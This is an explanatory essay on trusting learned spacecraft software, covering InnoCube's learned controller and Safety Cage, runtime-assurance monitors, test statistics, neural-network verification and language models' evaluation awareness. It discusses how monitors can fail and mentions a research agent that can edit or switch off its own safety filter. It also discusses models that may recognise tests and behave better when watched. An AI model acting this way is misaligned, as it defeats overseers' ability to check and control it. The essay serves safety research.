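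Operators supervised the first experiments live, during radio passes of at most about 12 minutes. Later, the satellite could run a list of commands out of contact for up to 15 minutes. The network used for the first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, had never trained with the new limits, but the satellite still settled within one degree of the target after 114 seconds. The team then retrained the network with a penalty for turning faster than ten degrees per second, a margin the satellite's operators had recommended. The rotation limit therefore influenced the network's behaviour during training, and the Safety Cage enforced it separately in flight.

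In December the learned controller performed one set of seven manoeuvres and another of six. It settled within one degree every time, but generally took longer than in simulation. In the first set it took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit and 14 to 38 in simulation. Part of the difference came from the wheels, which sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a fault that the training had not included.

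InnoCube's standard controller reached the same accuracy in three of the seven manoeuvres and two of the six. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison. The main mission required the satellite to point only to within 17 degrees at the strictest, and nobody had tuned the standard controller after launch. The team also measured direction by adding up gyroscope readings, so the figures show how close the satellite came to its own estimate of the target. An outside reference, such as a star tracker, might have revealed errors in that estimate.

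The project did reject one change on safety grounds, though not because the network was opaque. The team wanted to run both attitude control computers at once to fully cancel the satellite's own magnetism, but the design keeps one as a spare. The project scrapped the update to protect that spare, so the network had to work with partial compensation.

The Safety Cage never intervened during the experiments. This is a good sign for the controller, but it means the shutdown was never tested in flight on a misbehaving network. The flight software's protections against AEGIS were also never tested by misbehavior in flight.

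In *World Premiere in Space* (11 November 2025), published before the December experiments, the University of Würzburg announced that AI could be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". The researcher Frank Puppe expected the result to increase acceptance of AI significantly. Both claims come from the developers alone, and the evidence is only a few short manoeuvres by a technology demonstrator that was safe when nobody was steering it.

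### Rules for learned flight software

The Würzburg team took the idea of the Safety Cage from a machine learning handbook that the European Cooperation for Space Standardization published in 2024. The team also followed the handbook's proposal to list the ways the system could fail and rank them by severity before choosing limits. The handbook is advisory, so the team chose to follow it, and other European missions are not required to.

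NASA's requirement for Astrobee was more general, so it could cover a learned controller without mentioning one. The agency checks every software change and experiment for the robots in its ground laboratory before flight, and the learned network went through the same check. JPL's 2025 design principles are similarly general, requiring a spacecraft to protect itself against incorrect commands regardless of who or what wrote them.

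Formal verification, which the Remote Agent researchers had hoped would win managers over, is still limited for learned systems. Hobbs and colleagues write that methods for verifying neural networks still handle only small state spaces and short periods. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that learned control cannot yet be formally verified to the same level as traditional methods, and Djebko and colleagues list verification among the work still to do.

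Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting deadlock a "trust gap". Operators won't trust the software without extensive tests, and won't allow extensive tests until they trust it. Hobbs and colleagues propose a sequence of tests similar to the pyramid of testbeds for Remote Agent. The network first controls a simple simulation, then a detailed one, then runs on the flight processor with a simulator attached, and finally runs with real wheels and sensors. They insist that the simulator respond to the network's commands at every stage. Spacecraft tests often replay recorded data instead, which can confirm that a program runs but can't show where its decisions would take the vehicle.

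A later stage uses robots to imitate the spacecraft's motion. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, a robot that is off by a centimetre produces an error equivalent to ten metres. These errors test how well the controller tolerates noise.

These proposals add two kinds of monitor in flight. A "watchdog" checks the network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about to get worse. This is the closest they come to inspecting the software's reasoning, although it produces a warning, not an explanation of the decision. Separate guardrails enforce the hard limits through runtime assurance.

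InnoCube's Safety Cage mostly reacted when the satellite reached a limit. A safety filter can act earlier by altering a command before the spacecraft reaches one. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) trained a network to turn a spacecraft without pointing it into a forbidden zone, such as the area around the Sun, and tested it in simulation with and without such a filter. In repeated runs under varied conditions, the network sometimes pointed the spacecraft into the zone without the filter but never with it.

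Such a filter calculates the spacecraft's margin from the forbidden zone and limits how fast that margin may shrink. If the rule lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth of its current size each second, the spacecraft may approach at one degree per second when it is ten degrees away, and at a tenth of a degree per second when it is one degree away. If the network's command would exceed the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that obeys the rule. The filter can do this without an explanation of the network's choice, but it needs the correct direction of the zone and a correct model of how the spacecraft responds. An error in either could let the spacecraft enter the zone.

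Hobbs and colleagues have taken a learned attitude controller through their own sequence of tests to a trial in orbit. Their hardware tests on the ground had not yet included wheel or sensor faults, although such faults readily occur in space, as they did with InnoCube's sluggish wheels.

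## Which sources of confidence carry over to learned systems

The limits placed on InnoCube's learned controller would have worked just as well on a planner, a person typing commands or a random number generator. Other sources of confidence depend on how the software works internally, so a method that helped engineers trust a symbolic planner may not help them trust a neural network.

### Gates that the software does not control

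Restricting scope requires a short list of commands with known effects and a gate that blocks everything else. Flight rules require the same gate and a way to calculate whether a command will break a limit. Engineers build these safeguards outside the software they constrain, as they did with the RAX Manager on Deep Space 1, the bridge on EO-1 and the Safety Cage on InnoCube, so learned software doesn't have to supply them.

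An off switch needs a stop command that bypasses the learned software and a safe state for the vehicle to return to. Astrobee could hold its position, and InnoCube could tumble harmlessly. Whether such a state exists depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, so an off switch works as well for a learned controller as for a planner.

The gate protects operators only if the software can't alter it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent, driven by a large language model, that tries to improve a learned docking controller. An optional filter can change each thrust command to keep the approaching spacecraft out of a forbidden zone. The agent can edit this filter and decides whether to use it. This makes sense in research that compares designs, but on a real mission operators would have to keep that decision for themselves.

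The agent's target has a similar weakness because it combines the distance from the docking point and the share of time spent in the forbidden zone into a single score, averaged over 128 starting positions. A controller could in principle make up for a brief intrusion by docking more accurately, a tradeoff that a flight rule would never allow.

Penalties during training don't replace a gate either. In the docking tasks of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), the network loses a point if it comes within 20 metres of its target at more than 0.2 metres per second. The penalty makes fast approaches rarer but doesn't rule them out, and the study also used a separate filter to enforce speed limits.

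### When a monitor must take over

A gate that reacts only when a limit is exceeded may act too late, because a moving spacecraft can't stop at once. Runtime assurance avoids this by calculating at every step whether a safe way out still exists and overriding the controller before none is left.

Suppose a learned controller is bringing a small spacecraft towards a station at 0.2 metres per second, and operators have not yet cleared it to dock. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, so it needs 20 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 0.1 metres per second, so it travels 2 metres in that time. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance to 8 metres.

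The monitor checks once a second whether the spacecraft could still stop in time if it followed the controller for one more second. The spacecraft needs 2 metres to stop. At 2.3 metres from the station, another second would leave 2.1 metres, which is enough. At 2.1 metres, another second would leave only 1.9, so the monitor discards the controller's command and brakes. The spacecraft stops 10 centimetres from the station.

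The calculation uses distance, speed and braking power, and an error in any of them can make the monitor brake too late. If the spacecraft is moving at 0.25 metres per second but the sensor reports 0.2, it needs over 3 metres to stop and hits the station at about 0.14 metres per second. A monitor that relied on DART's faulty navigation would never have braked. Engineers therefore add a margin for sensor error and, where they can, give the monitor its own sensor.

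Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, work through a fuller example with a 12-kilogram satellite. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at contact and rises by about 0.004 for every metre of separation, reaching 0.6 at 100 metres and 4.3 at a kilometre. The safe region also depends on the thrusters, because a satellite within its speed limit now may be unable to slow down fast enough to obey it a minute later.

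Engineers can define the safe region with a formula, as in this example, or with a backup manoeuvre they trust. With a backup, the monitor repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre from the satellite's current state, and the learned controller may continue as long as the backup would stay within the limits. Simulating further ahead extends the guarantee but takes more computing time. Dunlap and colleagues use a backup that leads to an elliptical path around the target, which the satellite can follow without fuel while operators investigate. Their design also lets an operator pause the learned controller and keep the backup active until a set condition is met.

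Such guarantees hold only under stated conditions. *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reports a simulated docking that stayed within its constraints despite random disturbances and ended at 0.11 metres per second, but the disturbances had a known maximum size. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* notes that a poor controller can still miss the dock even with a safety filter.

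### Work with no safe region to write down

The docking calculation relies on the known physics of the vehicle and its surroundings, which stays the same whatever software is in control. The monitor has to track only six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Dunlap and colleagues warn that for complex systems a precise safe region can be impossible to state concisely, and open-ended computer work is a clear case.

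Suppose an office lets a language model manage its files and asks it to free some disk space. Deleting a folder of old logs is harmless unless an auditor has asked to see them. The command is the same either way, and the auditor's request may exist only in an email or in someone's memory. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need a formula for which files people still want, which nobody can write.

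Permitted steps can also combine to cause harm. A model allowed to read customer records and edit a public web page could publish the records, although each action passes a check on its own. In the docking example, position and velocity contain all the history that matters, but here the monitor would have to follow the information from the records, even after the model has summarised or reworded it.

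There may be no equivalent of braking, either. An operator can stop the model but can't recall a message that someone has already read. The backup method doesn't help, because it depends on predicting the consequences of an action, which nobody knows how to calculate.

Operators can still use these methods if they make the work less open-ended. They can cut off network access, cap spending, keep copies so that deletions are reversible, and require a person to approve outgoing messages. A program can enforce each of these limits without judging the model's intentions, but each limit also prevents some of the work that made the model useful.

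### What a clean test record proves

Testing needs only inputs and outputs, so testers can apply it to a neural network as easily as to a planner. A simple formula shows how much confidence a run of successes can give.

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

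(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages contain one.

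The table applies the calculation to some of the learned systems that have flown, using the exact formula for the two short records.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 Perseverance drives on AI-generated routes | 78% of drives |
| 13 InnoCube manoeuvres | 21% of manoeuvres |
| 300 trials | 1% |
| 30,000 trials | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

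Remote Agent shows how little a few hundred hours of testing can rule out. Its deadlock never appeared in over 300 hours on the flight testbed, but that record is compatible with a rate of up to one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, a 24-hour run would have about a 21% chance of a deadlock. The failure in flight was bad luck, but the ground tests had not shown it to be very unlikely.

The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, that testers notice every failure, and that the software doesn't change. A hundred simulated drives over one stretch of terrain count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials. InnoCube's training simulator left out the wheels' slow response, so no number of runs in it could have measured the effect.

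The rule also ignores prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should include such knowledge, and that deliberately cautious limits can mislead when used in later calculations. An engineer who knows how reaction wheels behave has good reason to expect InnoCube to fail less than 21% of the time. But this knowledge is mostly about the satellite, and engineers know much less in advance about what a network will do with an unfamiliar input.

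Symbolic software also let testers choose tests by reading the domain model, as Remote Agent's team did to find the start times at which a plan would change shape. In a common neural network design, each unit either passes on a signal or blocks it, and the network's behaviour changes whenever a unit switches. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, about 10⁹⁰, and hardly any of them correspond to a condition an engineer could name. Testers can still try the boundaries of the task, such as the start of an eclipse, but the network's behaviour may change elsewhere.

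### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can break the rule of three's assumptions in a way that no earlier flight software could, because some can tell when they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and often worked out what a test was for. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compares publicly downloadable models from several families and finds that larger ones are better at detecting tests.

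*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. For each model, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the numbers passing through the model's layers, was trained to separate the two. Given one prompt of each kind, every model's probe picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

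This result shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model behaves better because of it. Test prompts may just have a different style, which a probe could detect even if the model doesn't use it.

If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, a long clean record can be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which would normally put an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If it recognised 90% of them and would have been less careful otherwise, only 300 tests were informative, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognised them all, the record gives no bound. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised.

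The problem of models detecting that they are being tested mainly concerns general-purpose models. InnoCube's network received only numbers about the satellite's motion, with no text or context that could identify a test. For small controllers like this one, testers have to worry more about whether the simulator matches the spacecraft.

### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof covers every permitted input, including those a tester would never think of. It needs a precisely stated property and a network that current programs can analyse.

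Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units. The first unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the property to prove is that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the total between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the property. The program then considers positive and negative x separately. If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero, so the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero, so the total is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

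Real networks need far more splits, and the best programs succeed by making estimates tight enough to avoid most of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on problems where a program has a limited time to prove a property of a network or produce an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition's two tracks contained 30 sets of problems, up from 25 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

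| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | The drone returns to stable flight | 80 of 80 |
| Filter for sentences put to a chatbot | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten safety rules | 186 of 186 |
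| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for an indoor robot | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements don't change the label | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" includes counterexamples. For the chatbot filter, 662 of the 1,080 answers were inputs that broke the property.

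How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of parameters than on its design and the size of the region the proof must cover. Transformers, the design behind language models, combine signals in ways that are harder to bound tightly. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A language model such as Llama 3.1 70B has nearly a million times as many parameters.

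Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result is doubtful. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set excluded most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be detected.

Most of the properties are also modest. The robot's classifier must give the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, but a working robot moves much further than that between pictures. In the chatbot set, the proof covers a classifier that receives 30 numbers summarising a sentence. A separate, much larger model produces those numbers, and nobody has proved anything about that model.

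The drone controller is closest to a spacecraft, but its proof leaves out the equations of motion. Its designers replaced them with another small network trained to imitate them, so the proof covers only that approximation. InnoCube's controller has about 11,000 parameters, fewer than ACAS Xu, so its size would not be the obstacle. But it has 39 inputs where ACAS Xu has five, and a useful proof would have to cover a manoeuvre lasting a minute or more, with the uncertainty from each second carrying over into the next.

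The verification programs also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof can't be checked this way. The organisers want programs eventually to produce proofs that others can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its results.

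The program vibecheck, which its developers built over two months mostly by instructing Claude, took second place. The organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but it is limited because the correct answers to many problems are unknown.

Finding failures is much easier than proving there are none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, starts by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring the network closer to breaking the property. It found all 662 counterexamples in the chatbot set but only 161 of the 418 proofs. For testers who have no domain model to read, such a search is the nearest substitute for Remote Agent's hand-picked cases, but they must still define what counts as a failure.

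### Readable outputs and their causes

A learned system can produce output that people can read and check, as Perseverance's drivers did with the generated routes in December 2025. Readable software can also show why it chose an action. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that people often need to know this about autonomous software, as well as what it did and when. They recommend giving the important decisions to a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and rules. Under one rule in their example, an agent that wants to eat, has money and has no food goes to the shop. The program acts by applying such rules, so the rule a person reads is the actual cause of the action.

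Fisher and colleagues use model checking to establish that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be dangerous, but not that its beliefs are true. If a rover believes that soft sand is firm, it can pass the check and still get stuck. The researchers accept this because nobody can model the real world exactly, and because they judge people similarly, by whether someone made the safest choice given what they knew.

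A language model's explanation doesn't have this connection to the model's actions. If the explanation is that a route bends left to avoid sand, engineers can test it by removing the sand from the image and generating the route again. If the route still bends, the sand was not the reason, or at least not the only one. Engineers would have to repeat such tests for every explanation that matters.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* likewise distinguishes what a model represents internally about being tested from what it writes or does about it. Operators who read only the text could miss the internal representation.

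### New versions and old records

A track record applies to the software that produced it. EO-1's team could upload a new version and test mainly the parts that had changed. When developers retrain a neural network, every parameter may change, so they can't be sure that any part will behave as before. Under the strict assumptions of the rule of three, the count of successful trials restarts at zero after retraining.

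That is probably too harsh if developers used the same training method and the new version does equally well on the old tests. The argument for using prior knowledge applies here, but someone has to judge how much weight to give the old record. This is harder if the new version is also larger. If larger models recognise tests more easily, the same results on the old tests are weaker evidence for the new version than they were for its predecessor.

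Operators can avoid part of the problem by freezing the network, as the InnoCube team did during each experiment. A mission that relies on a commercial language model would need the supplier to keep the old version available.

The safeguards around a network can keep their track record when the network changes, if they have one. Astrobee's fallback has one success, but InnoCube's Safety Cage has none, because it never had to act. Operators could build such a record by deliberately running a bad controller in safe conditions and checking that the safeguard stops it. The Deep Space 1 team did something similar when it simulated a stuck camera switch in flight.

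### Whether operators need to see inside

Some researchers think outside checks are enough. Dunlap and colleagues design their safety filters to work independently of the controller, which may be a person or a program. Human pilots are also given control without anyone inspecting their brains. The record in space supports this view for narrow tasks. EO-1's image classifier, Astrobee and InnoCube all operated even though nobody could explain the network's individual choices.

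*Verification for space robotics* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues) shows how a component that nobody can verify formally might fit into a larger system. In its example of a rover, each component has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers can prove properties of the planner and of the agent that picks a plan, but they can only test the vision system. The paper counts three available methods for each of four components, finds that 9 of the 12 apply, and expresses this as 75% confidence. The figure is not very informative, because it gives the vision system's missing proof the same weight as any other gap. If the vision system mistakes a boulder for a shadow, the rover can drive into it even though the proofs about the planner still hold.

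The opposing view is that giving software broad authority will require people to inspect the internal causes of its choices. On this view, such inspection is one of the few options left in open-ended work, because nobody can write down the safe region, models may recognise when they are being tested, and proofs don't work for networks of the necessary size. Fisher and colleagues make a version of this argument when they call neural networks "often quite opaque" and prefer to leave the important choices to a program with explicit reasons.

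This argument establishes a need, but inspection may not be able to meet it. The probes for evaluation awareness are an early attempt, and their accuracy is still low for a safeguard. Suppose a probe only just reaches the 70% level, and its scores for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width. If operators accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts, the probe will catch only about 18% of the prompts it is meant to detect. A probe is also a learned system, so operators would need a way to test it on models that might behave differently during the test.
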